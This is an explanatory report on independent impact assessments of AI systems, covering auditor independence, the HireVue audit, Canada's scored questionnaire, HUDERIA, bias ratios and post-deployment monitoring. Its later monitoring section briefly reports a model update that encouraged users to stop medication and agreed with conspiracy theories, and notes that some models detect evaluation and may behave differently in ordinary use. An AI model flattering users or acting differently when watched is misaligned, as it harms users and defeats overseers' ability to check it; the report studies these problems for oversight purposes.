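# AI systems in use without independent impact assessments: the evidence, the methods and the law

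## What an AI impact assessment is and what makes it independent

An AI impact assessment is a structured, documented judgement of whom an AI system could affect, how severely and how likely, and what its makers or users will do about it. Such systems rank job applicants, price loans, flag benefit claims for fraud and help doctors read scans. An organisation can assess a system before putting it to use, while it runs, at both stages or not at all. Where an assessment exists, the company that sells or runs the system has often written it or hired the people who did, which is why researchers and legislators have taken an interest in *independent* assessment.

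The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the international standard for AI impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. The standard gives guidance on judging how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society, and it recommends repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after release. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a paper by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, who ask for more than documentation. They argue that the documented impacts have to match the harms people suffer as closely as possible, and that some forum has to have the power to make the developer change the system.

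### An example: ranking job applicants

HireVue sells software that employers use to sort candidates. In 2020 it had a consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), examine one of its products. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the product records candidates' answers to interview questions by webcam, has them play psychometric games, and uses both to score them on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. The scores are used to rank candidates; those at the top go on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom are rejected, and a human reviewer looks at the rest.

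An assessor of such a tool would want to know:

- For which jobs and which applicants did the developer design it, and is the employer using it for those?
- Do the scores predict how well someone does the job? (ORCAA checked something narrower: whether they matched the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given.)
- Do some groups pass less often than others? American hiring guidelines supply a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it falls below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93 and the tool clears the bar.
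- Who cannot take the test on equal terms, because of an accent, a speech disorder or unfamiliarity with app-style games? What happens to people who decline to take it?
- Does anyone at the employer look at the candidates near the bottom, and can a rejected candidate contest the result?
- If the answers are bad, who will change what, and who will check that they did?

ORCAA asked everyone it interviewed one question: "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" The interviewees included HireVue's own data scientists and lawyers, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then put their concerns in a grid, discussed with HireVue which ones could make the product fail, and recorded what HireVue planned to do about each.

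### Audits, benchmarks, conformity checks and certificates

ORCAA called this work an audit, and in practice "audit" and "impact assessment" are often used interchangeably. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by their output. An audit measures a system against stated criteria and reaches a verdict, such as pass or fail. An impact assessment is open-ended and produces something like a prioritised list of risks. By that distinction, much of ORCAA's work was impact assessment, and ORCAA warns readers not to treat the "areas of concern" in its report as failures to meet an agreed standard. The difference matters because an audit can reach a correct verdict on its criteria and leave a larger question unexamined. Auditors of a rival hiring product, Pymetrics, examined the code and found it largely free of social bias,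 but according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* they did not address whether the software picked the best applicants.

A model benchmark is narrower still. It is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model, usually before release. HELM, a well-known suite, covers accuracy, robustness, calibration and some aspects of fairness. Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that such suites mostly detect disparities in a model's outputs under controlled conditions. A benchmark scores only the model, so it doesn't reflect an employer's decision to reject the bottom third of ranked applicants without reading their applications.

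A conformity assessment checks that a product meets legal requirements. The EU's AI Act uses the term, and Lam and colleagues cite an argument that such an assessment amounts to auditing under another name. The assessment covers only the listed requirements, so it can miss effects that the legislator did not foresee.

Certifying how an organisation manages AI is different from assessing a system's impact. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how a company organises its AI work, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) presents the impact-assessment standard as a companion to it. A company can hold a certificate for its procedures even if no one has examined how a particular product affects particular people. In the HireVue case, certification stood in for assessment on one point. Some interviewees worried that candidates' videos could leak. ORCAA, which had no expertise in cybersecurity, noted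 that HireVue held several security certifications and accepted the company's assurances.

### Who controls the assessor

The *developer* of an AI system builds it or puts it on the market (called the "provider" in EU law), and the *deployer* uses it in its own work, as an employer uses a hiring tool. A first-party assessment, or self-assessment, is done by the developer or the deployer. A second-party assessment is done by an outside body hired by the developer, the deployer or a funder of the system. A third-party assessment is done by a body that has not built, sold or used the system and was not hired by anyone who has. In this report, only third-party assessments count as independent.

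Other writers define independence differently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems across industries, classifies a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as third-party, although Facebook engaged the non-profit that carried it out. It also notes that a review by a paid consultant may not qualify as external oversight. Lam and colleagues accept an assessor paid by the assessed company if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is the norm in financial auditing. They have a commercial interest in this position because their firm, BABL AI, performs such audits.

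Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, rate independence on a scale based on who controls the auditor, rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question. Self-review scores 0, and review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. An audit by a separate organisation that the audited party engages and pays scores 2. An audit can reach 3 only if someone other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable access rights. They place most third-party audits of algorithms at 2. ORCAA's work for HireVue also belongs there.

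The top grade requires several conditions, and an assessor can meet some without meeting others. The most familiar condition concerns payment. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could take its business to another, which gave agencies an incentive to rate favourably. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same incentive wherever an AI company chooses its own evaluator. A fee that does not depend on the result helps only partly, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Auditors who also sell advice to the companies they audit have a further conflict of interest, which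 *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats as serious.

A company can pay for an assessment without choosing the assessor. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority orders an expert review of a firm, the firm always pays, but the authority can appoint the reviewer itself. American drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their trials but cannot choose the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, want a similar system for AI, in which companies would pay into a common fund and an administrator outside their control would assign the evaluators.

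Independence also depends on access, because an assessor with no obligations to a company may still rely on it for records. Kalkar and colleagues recount how the auditor general of Michigan tried to audit the algorithmic system of the state's unemployment insurance agency. The agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for its data and did not produce credible, complete and timely records. The obstacle was access to those records, not the auditor's budget or appointment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that AI firms are reluctant to give auditors access to their models, and that auditors short of data or computing power can run fewer tests and have less confidence in their findings.

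The final step is deciding whether to publish the audit. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) found that nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audit reports. It also quoted Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, on why prospective clients walk away: their lawyers fear that the company will lose "plausible deniability" if an audit documents a problem it cannot fix. HireVue did publish its ORCAA audit, and its announcement, *Industry leadership*, quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The full report limits that finding to a single use case and says that ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes it had made. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* remarked that the report contains no analysis of training data or code.

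One of these conditions can improve while the others do not. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their laboratories, which is a gain in access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen.

### What the developer and the deployer can each see

Even a fully independent assessor needs information from both the developer and the deployer. The developer holds what Kalkar and colleagues call upstream information: training data, design choices, test results and version records. Downstream information, which is about the system in use, has to come from the deployer. It includes operating logs, complaints and how staff treat the system's output, and often nobody collects it.

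The HireVue report shows the limits of what a developer can observe. The company tested its scores for gaps by gender, age, race and ethnicity, but could test for gaps by religion or disability only when customers had the data. Its records showed which candidates abandoned an assessment midway, but not who gave up before starting. The employer is better placed to learn such things but cannot see how the model arrives at a score. Shea Brown of BABL AI, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*, says the actual disparate impact occurs in the hiring manager's decision, so an assessment should study how the tool influences that manager. New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, makes employers responsible for proving that an audit was done. Several employers can share one audit if it includes their data, and some vendors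 have taken on the job themselves.

The supply chain is longer when a vendor builds its product on a general-purpose model, which can serve many uses its developer did not choose. If the finished tool discriminates, the cause may lie in the underlying model, in the vendor's changes to it or in the employer's misuse of the tool. Raman and colleagues argue that unless companies disclose who supplies whom, each can blame another and nobody fixes the fault.

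### Before use and during use

A pre-deployment assessment rests on assumptions about how people will behave. HireVue worried that its algorithm would treat some groups unfairly when their recorded answers contained very little, so it sent such recordings, about 5% of the total, to human reviewers. Later analysis, prompted by the audit, showed that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, so this safeguard affected ethnic groups unevenly. It took records of real candidates to reveal the new disparity. Systems also change after launch. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a new version of a model needs a new review, and that a finding about one workplace or population does not automatically apply to another.

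Waiting for evidence from use can also harm the first people to go through the system. By the time a pattern shows in the data, some applicants have been rejected and the employer has signed a contract. Methods that depend on people reporting harm are even weaker because, as Raman and colleagues observe, those affected may not realise that anything has happened to them. For example, a rejected applicant seldom knows how the tool scored anyone else.

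### Origins, to 2019

AI impact assessments are modelled on those in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement describing how a proposed action would affect the human environment. Privacy impact assessments applied the method to personal data, and since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing.

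*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, April 2018), written for the research institute AI Now, proposed a version for automated decisions by public agencies. Reisman and colleagues thought DPIAs were too closed because they were not published and had no built-in review by outside researchers. Under their scheme, an agency would assess each system itself, disclose it to the public before acquiring it, take comments, give outside researchers access once it was running, and face a challenge if the assessment was deficient. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. Reisman and colleagues wanted the scheme to apply however an agency obtained a system, and cited New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform for free, which made the platform less visible to the city council.

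Governments adopted self-assessment more readily than outside scrutiny. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes as checklist-style. *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, dates the directive to 1 April 2019. In EPIC's comparison, the directive provides for publication but not third-party testing, and the EU's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) provides for neither. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress, would have extended impact assessments to companies with large numbers of users.

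### Four kinds of gap

A claim that AI systems lack independent impact assessments can therefore refer to any of four situations:

- nobody has assessed the system;
- only an interested party has, meaning the developer, the deployer or someone in their pay;
- somebody assessed it before launch and nobody has looked since;
- an assessment exists, but the public cannot read it.

One system can have several of these gaps at once. A ministry that fills in its own assessment form before launch and does not publish it still has three of the four. HireVue's product had only the problem of the interested party, because ORCAA examined it while employers were using it and reported on it publicly. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an assessment was never made or just never released, so any count of missing assessments is uncertain.

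Not every AI system needs an independent impact assessment. Reisman and colleagues saw no reason for an agency to assess the spell-checker in its word processor. Kalkar and colleagues consider a developer's internal testing sufficient in some cases. They would have lawmakers decide which systems need more by looking at how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are and whether they can contest a decision. On those criteria, the same model may need independent assessment when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

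## How an assessment is carried out before a system is used

Once an organisation decides that a system needs an assessment, most methods follow roughly the same sequence. The assessors describe the system and its purpose, identify the people it could affect, gather evidence, rate how severe and how likely each harm is, and choose measures to reduce the harms. Managers then decide whether to go ahead, a named official or executive signs, and the organisation publishes the result or files it. Teams often repeat the sequence, since finding a harm late can lead them to revise their original description of the system.

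How a team describes a system limits what the rest of the assessment can examine. A team could describe a hiring tool as software that scores interviews, or as a hiring process in which a ranking determines who meets the employer. The narrower description leaves out the manager who never looks at the bottom of the list. Canadian federal departments answer a fixed set of questions, published in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). They state why they want to automate, whether they considered alternatives to automation, what would happen if they did not deploy the system, and whether it will make the decision itself or support an officer.

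The next step is to consider the people the system affects, who are often not the people using it. Canadian departments have to say whether some clients will suffer worse effects than others, and how much it would matter if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. Many methods, including ORCAA's, have a consultation step so that staff can ask about these effects instead of guessing. The Canadian form distinguishes between consulting colleagues, outside bodies such as universities and unions, and the clients the system will affect most. A department that did not consult those clients must explain why. The organisation still chooses whom to consult, and people consulted after it has signed the contract can change very little.

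Evidence is limited at this stage because nobody has yet used the system on real cases. Assessors rely on test results, the data behind the model, a pilot if there was one, and the history of whatever the system will replace. Canadian departments report whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have complained about the existing service. They also report whether the training data represent the people the department serves, and whether any variable could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Insiders have better access to all this than outsiders, but they tend to test for the failures they thought of while building the system.

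To rate the harms, assessors estimate severity and likelihood separately. If a fraud detector wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants, and 200,000 honest people claim, the ministry should expect 2,000 false accusations. How bad each one is depends on whether payments stop while an investigator looks into the case, which the error rate doesn't show. The 1% is also a forecast, and it holds only if the test cases resembled the real ones.

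A mitigation can reduce the likelihood of a harm or its severity. For example, better training data may make false flags rarer, while a fast appeal shortens the damage they cause. After choosing the measures, the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can proceed, proceed on conditions, narrow the use or stop. By then a project usually has a budget, a supplier and a launch date, so its managers may find it hard to recommend stopping. Outside assessors don't have to meet the launch date, but few have the power to delay it.

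### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has turned this sequence into a form that produces a score. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how federal departments are run. The tool's May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments must use it for systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. They fill in the form at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the team built. They publish the second completed form. The secretariat advises departments to use a multi-disciplinary team and requires them to consult their lawyers.

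Each answer carries points, up to a maximum for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the department reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, risk of exploitation, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it does, who built and configured it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning, use of protected characteristics |
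| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as social assistance or immigration |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and ecosystems; duration and reversibility |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources, security classification, bias |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, when, and what they said |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
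| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The raw impact score, as a percentage of 169, places the project in one of four levels, and the level determines the department's duties. Most of the duties in the table below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Outside experts | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
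|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | System may decide alone | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one | System may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

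At every level, the department must test for bias, monitor outcomes and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. Further requirements increase with the level. For a Level I system, the department need only publish a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must give people the reasons when it refuses them a benefit or service. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, so the current wording may be stricter in places.

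The mitigation score enters through a single rule. If it is below 80% of the maximum, it has no effect on the result. If it reaches 80%, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score:

- mitigation below 80%: current score = raw score
- mitigation 80% or more: current score = 0.85 × raw score

Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs 62 points. Take a project with a raw score of 56%, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there. With 62, its current score becomes 0.85 × 56% = 47.6%, which is Level II. (One could also read the rule as taking off 15 percentage points. That would give 41%, and the project would land in Level II all the same.)

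That one point removes several duties. A person no longer has to make the final decision, the deputy head no longer has to approve the system, and staff need documentation but not training courses. The department also no longer has to show reviewers its continuity and contingency plans, which the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists only for Levels III and IV. It must still consult at least one expert. On the 0.85 reading, the deduction can lower any Level III project with a raw score up to about 58% to Level II. It can also lower a Level IV project with a raw score up to about 88% to Level III, which removes the need for Treasury Board approval.

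The rule gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early, and a well-guarded system arguably needs less supervision than a poorly guarded one. But the mitigation points don't have to relate to the risks that produced the raw score. A department can earn them for audit trails, version logs and access to feedback, and so avoid the duty to have a person decide, even if the system's main problem is that it misjudges people with disabilities. It can also reach the threshold without any consultation, because the consultation questions are worth 10 of the 77 points and the remaining 67 are 87% of the maximum.

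Because points are added up, a system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions, and no points anywhere else, would also score only 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. In practice such a system would score points elsewhere, for example for using personal information. Still, the data questions together carry slightly more weight than the questions about what happens to people, and a grave effect on a few people can add little to the total.

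### Where the Canadian score depends on judgement

Many of the inputs are opinions, although the arithmetic looks objective. The respondent rates the decision's possible effects on rights and freedoms, on equality and dignity, on health, on economic interests and on ecosystems, each as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high". The respondent also judges how long the effects could last and whether they are reversible. Officials might call a refused application to extend a visitor's stay "likely reversible", because the person can apply again. A lawyer for applicants might choose "difficult to reverse", because some clients had to leave the country in the meantime. Both could defend their answers in the box for explanations, but the two answers would receive different points.

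The secretariat also instructs staff to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This works against the department on mitigation questions but in its favour on risk questions, since a team that has not found out about a risk gets a lower score than a team that looked and found one. An outside assessor would be more likely to treat a missing answer as a warning. At the design stage, many mitigation questions concern intentions, such as whether the team will test the data for bias. The answers become statements of fact only when the department completes the form again before launch.

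IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, scored one of its workflow systems at 52 for raw impact and 35 for mitigation, which put it at Level II with no deduction. A claims-workload tool in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scored 30 and 29, which put it at Level I, with no expert review and no notice to clients. The meaning of these scores depends on the version of the form. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximum scores of 126 for raw impact and 46 for mitigation. On that scale, the immigration system's 52 impact points are 41% of the maximum, and its 35 mitigation points are 76%, two points short of the deduction. On today's scale, 52 impact points would be 31%.

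In the same assessment, IRCC wrote that it might not disclose the system's rules to the public, to safeguard the integrity of the immigration system. This reason is plausible, since applicants who knew the rules could tailor their applications to them. But if IRCC withholds the rules, readers have only its description of them and cannot check whether they justify the answers on the form.

Expert review is the main check on the assessment. For Levels II to IV, the department must have the system reviewed before launch and publish the review or a plain-language summary. Under the Government of Canada guide, reviewers first compare the questionnaire answers with the supporting documents and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model. The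 guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's outputs, and they get access to the model "where possible".

These reviewers can correct a department, but in most cases they are second-party assessors, because the department that wants to use the system chooses them and may pay them. The guide lists payment for the review among possible conflicts of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. For IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* of a tool that sorts visitor record applications, the review summary came from Shared Services Canada, another federal body. The department writes a response to the review and may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers the report and response before the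 launch.

### HUDERIA and the ISO standard

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both public bodies and companies can use it, and it has no questionnaire that converts answers into a level. The Alan Turing Institute in London prepared the original proposal. The governments on the Council's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and supporting materials a year later. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the two. The method is not binding, and users may change the order of its four elements or use only some of them.

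The work normally starts with an analysis of context. The team sets out the system's purpose, its data, the degree of human involvement, who could be affected and who is responsible for what. It then looks for risk factors, meaning conditions that go along with a higher chance of harm whether or not they cause it. For a hiring tool these might include:

- in the setting where it will be used, a trade with a history of discrimination;
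- in its design, training data with few older applicants, or scores that nobody can explain;
- in its deployment, recruiters without training, or an employer tempted to use the scores for promotions as well.

From these the team maps the possible effects on particular rights and makes a first estimate of how serious they are. A triage follows, so that low-risk systems get a lighter assessment. By this point the team should also have asked whether an AI system is a suitable answer to the problem at all, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Insiders and outsiders may disagree at this early stage, because a team that has spent a year on a product is unlikely to conclude that something simpler, such as a phone call, would be enough.

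The team then consults people who might suffer the harms on its provisional list, and uses what it hears to correct the list and test the proposed remedies. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* summary, the form and depth of consultation should depend on the risks found so far. That is sensible for small projects, but it makes consultation depend on the quality of the context analysis. If the team missed a group or judged the risk to it to be low, it might not consult that group and so might not discover any error.

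The team then rates each harm on four variables. *Scale* is how serious the harm is. *Scope* is how many people it reaches, how vulnerable they are and over what period. *Reversibility* is whether they can be put back where they were. These three make up severity, and the fourth is *probability*. Suppose an interview tool gives low scores to people with a speech disorder. An employer might reason that losing one interview is a moderate harm, that it affects a few dozen applicants a year, that the firm can offer them another interview, and that the probability is unknown because the developer tested few such speakers. An outside assessor could accept these facts and still rate the harm as more severe, because if forty employers in the region use the same tool, the same people lose interview after interview, and a second chance at one firm reverses little of that harm.

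HUDERIA allows its users a "margin of appreciation" in deciding how to meet its goals, so two competent teams can weigh the same ratings differently. This makes results harder to compare than Canadian scores, but a severe harm to a small group still appears as a separate entry.

The last element is the mitigation plan, in which the team chooses measures to suit the severity and likelihood of each harm and, where appropriate, sets up ways for affected people to obtain a remedy. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a recruitment system biased against some groups, for which the plan could include adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls. Choosing between them also takes judgement, because an adjustment changes every score, while a human control works only if recruiters have the time and confidence to overrule the ranking.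 The team then reviews the assessment as the system or its surroundings change. The Council of Europe designed the method to be compatible with other frameworks, including the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that EU law requires of some deployers.

ISO/IEC 42005 mainly adds a way to organise assessments. A company following it decides in advance who carries out assessments, who approves them, when they must be repeated, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer examination or to be prohibited. The assessors record benefits as well as harms, and consider failures and foreseeable misuse along with the intended use. This addresses a weakness of one-off assessments, where each team invents its own procedure and a product manager can approve their own work. But the standard is guidance, does not require an outside assessor, and lets the company set its own thresholds. An insider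 could therefore define "sensitive" so narrowly that few systems would get closer examination.

### The impact ratio in a bias audit

Checking whether a tool favours some groups takes a much simpler calculation, and New York City requires a version of it for hiring tools. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women.

- Selection rate for men: 200 / 500 = 40%
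- Selection rate for women: 120 / 400 = 30%
- Impact ratio: 30% / 40% = 0.75

The ratio is below 0.8, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If it had selected eight more women, the rate for women would have been 32% and the ratio exactly 0.8.

Unlike the Canadian and HUDERIA ratings, this calculation gives the same result to anyone who repeats it with the same data. But the ratio doesn't show whether the people selected were good at the job, or whether those rejected would have been. It counts only people who completed the process, so a woman who gave up when the webcam test failed to load may not be included. It doesn't show how older women or Black women fared unless the auditor calculates their rates separately. It also improves if the employer treats the favoured group worse. Rejecting 13 more of the men would bring it above 0.8 even if no more women were selected.

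The ratio also does not account for the number of applicants. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap as large as the one above only about twice in a thousand tries. With a tenth of the applicants, 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio is still 0.75, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in three. A tool can also pass with the same percentage-point gap if its selection rates are higher. Rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten percentage points, as do 40% and 30%, but their ratio is 0.89.

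Judgement enters before the division, when the auditor decides what to count. "Selected" could mean a high score, an interview or a job offer. The auditor also has to decide whether to pool different jobs, which can reverse the finding. The 900 applicants might have applied for two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Rate for men | Rate for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 400 | 45 of 100 | 45% | 45% |
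| Office | 20 of 100 | 75 of 300 | 20% | 25% |
| Both together | 200 of 500 | 120 of 400 | 40% | 30% |

In neither job did the tool select women at a lower rate than men. The overall gap arises because most women applied for the office job, where the tool rejected most applicants of either sex. An auditor working for the vendor could reasonably report the jobs separately, which would show no disadvantage to women. An outside auditor might also report the pooled figure and ask why so few women had applied to the warehouse, whether the employer's advertisements had discouraged them, and why the standard for the office job was so much higher.

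## How a system is assessed once it is in use

The findings of a pre-launch assessment can stop being true even if the assessors made no mistakes. Once the system is in use, it is applied to whoever turns up, and the data, the software and the users' habits keep changing.

### Why earlier results stop holding

The people a system is used on may differ from those it was tested on. Suppose a hospital has a tool that flags 80% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The hospital tests the tool in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and then introduces it at general check-ups, where 2% do.

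| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General check-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of those) | 160 | 16 |
| Do not have the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of those) | 80 | 98 |
| All alarms | 240 | 114 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | **67%** | **14%** |

If a share *p* of patients have the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The developer could truthfully advertise the same sensitivity and specificity for both settings, even though six in seven alarms at the check-ups are false. Sensitivity may also fall, for instance if people at a routine check-up have milder disease that is harder to detect.

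Engineers call it drift when a model's inputs no longer resemble the data on which the developer trained it. This can happen even if the people stay the same, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a ministry rewords a question on its claim form.

People also find new uses for a system, particularly a general-purpose model. A chatbot that its developer tested on office work may end up answering children's questions about medicines.

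Developers update models that are already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with little announcement. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount that the new version encouraged users to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. An assessment of the earlier version would not have applied to the new one, and its author might not have known that the model had changed.

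Users also adapt to the system. Job applicants learn which phrases raise their score, and recruiters who come to trust a ranking stop reading the applications near the bottom. If the developer then retrains the model on the recruiters' decisions, the training data partly reflect the model's earlier output. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, warn that such feedback loops can amplify bias.

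A further difficulty is that some models can detect when somebody is evaluating them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say this raises the suspicion that the models behave differently in ordinary use. They wrote the study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance.

### Six methods and what they can show

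The table ranks the main ways of assessing a system in use, from weakest to strongest, by how well each can show that the system caused an effect. The weaker methods are still necessary because a complaint, for example, can reveal a harm that a trial's designers did not think to measure.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Performance monitoring | Logs, and correct answers to compare with the output | That inputs or error rates have changed |
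| Incident and complaint reports | People who notice a harm and know where to report it | That a kind of failure occurs |
| Testing through the public interface | Permission or ability to send many queries | How the output changes when the tester changes the input |
| Audit with access | Records, data and sometimes the model itself | Where a failure arises and whom it has affected |
| Comparison with a control group | Outcomes for similar cases handled without the system | Whether outcomes differ, and possibly why |
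| Randomised trial | Random allocation, large numbers and time | Whether the system caused the difference |

### Performance monitoring

In performance monitoring, the developer or deployer logs a system's inputs and outputs, and compares the outputs with the correct answers when those become available. For a tool that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, that takes a month. An employer using a hiring tool may wait a year to learn how well the new staff perform, and it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so it can't count how many of them were good candidates.

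Drift is easier to detect because the team needs only the inputs. The team can check whether this month's claimants differ in age or income from last year's. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and the error rate can rise even when the inputs stay the same, for example if fraudsters change tactics but fill in the form as before.

The team also has to distinguish real changes from random variation. If it checks an error rate every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, assuming the checks are independent. If it raises the threshold to avoid this, it will take longer to notice real problems.

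Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as a statistical problem. Society or a regulator would first set a constraint, such as a maximum gap in error rates between two groups. Auditors would then continuously estimate, from noisy and incomplete data, the risk that the system violates the constraint, and somebody would intervene when the risk passed an agreed threshold. The developer would use the result to update the model, and the audit would count as a success if the updated model met the constraint.

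Under the proposal, a problem could trigger action within weeks instead of at the next annual audit. But the proposal is a research agenda, not a finished tool. One method that Vadlamani and colleagues describe requires the audit data to be statistically interchangeable with the data used to calibrate the method, and drift can break that condition. Somebody also has to define the constraint, which is hard for a property as vague as safety.

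Practitioners report more basic obstacles. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, and they divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards, performance baselines and good sets of correct answers. They also asked who should do the monitoring and how often. Logs can contain personal data that a company may not share.

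The March 2026 study by Rao and colleagues describes these problems but does not prescribe methods. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, though they may also apply to deployers. In early December, NIST's list of AI updates still had only one item devoted to monitoring deployed systems in general, the March study, so a hospital or employer looking for a federal method would not find one there.

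### Incident reports and complaints

Monitoring covers what the team decided to log, but a report from an affected person can describe something the team did not log. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting narrowly, as formally notifying a government body. It treats the exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments as a separate activity. Public incident databases mostly collect news stories. The OECD's database, for example, gathers headlines from around the world. The contents of these databases therefore depend on what journalists cover, as well as on each database's own criteria.

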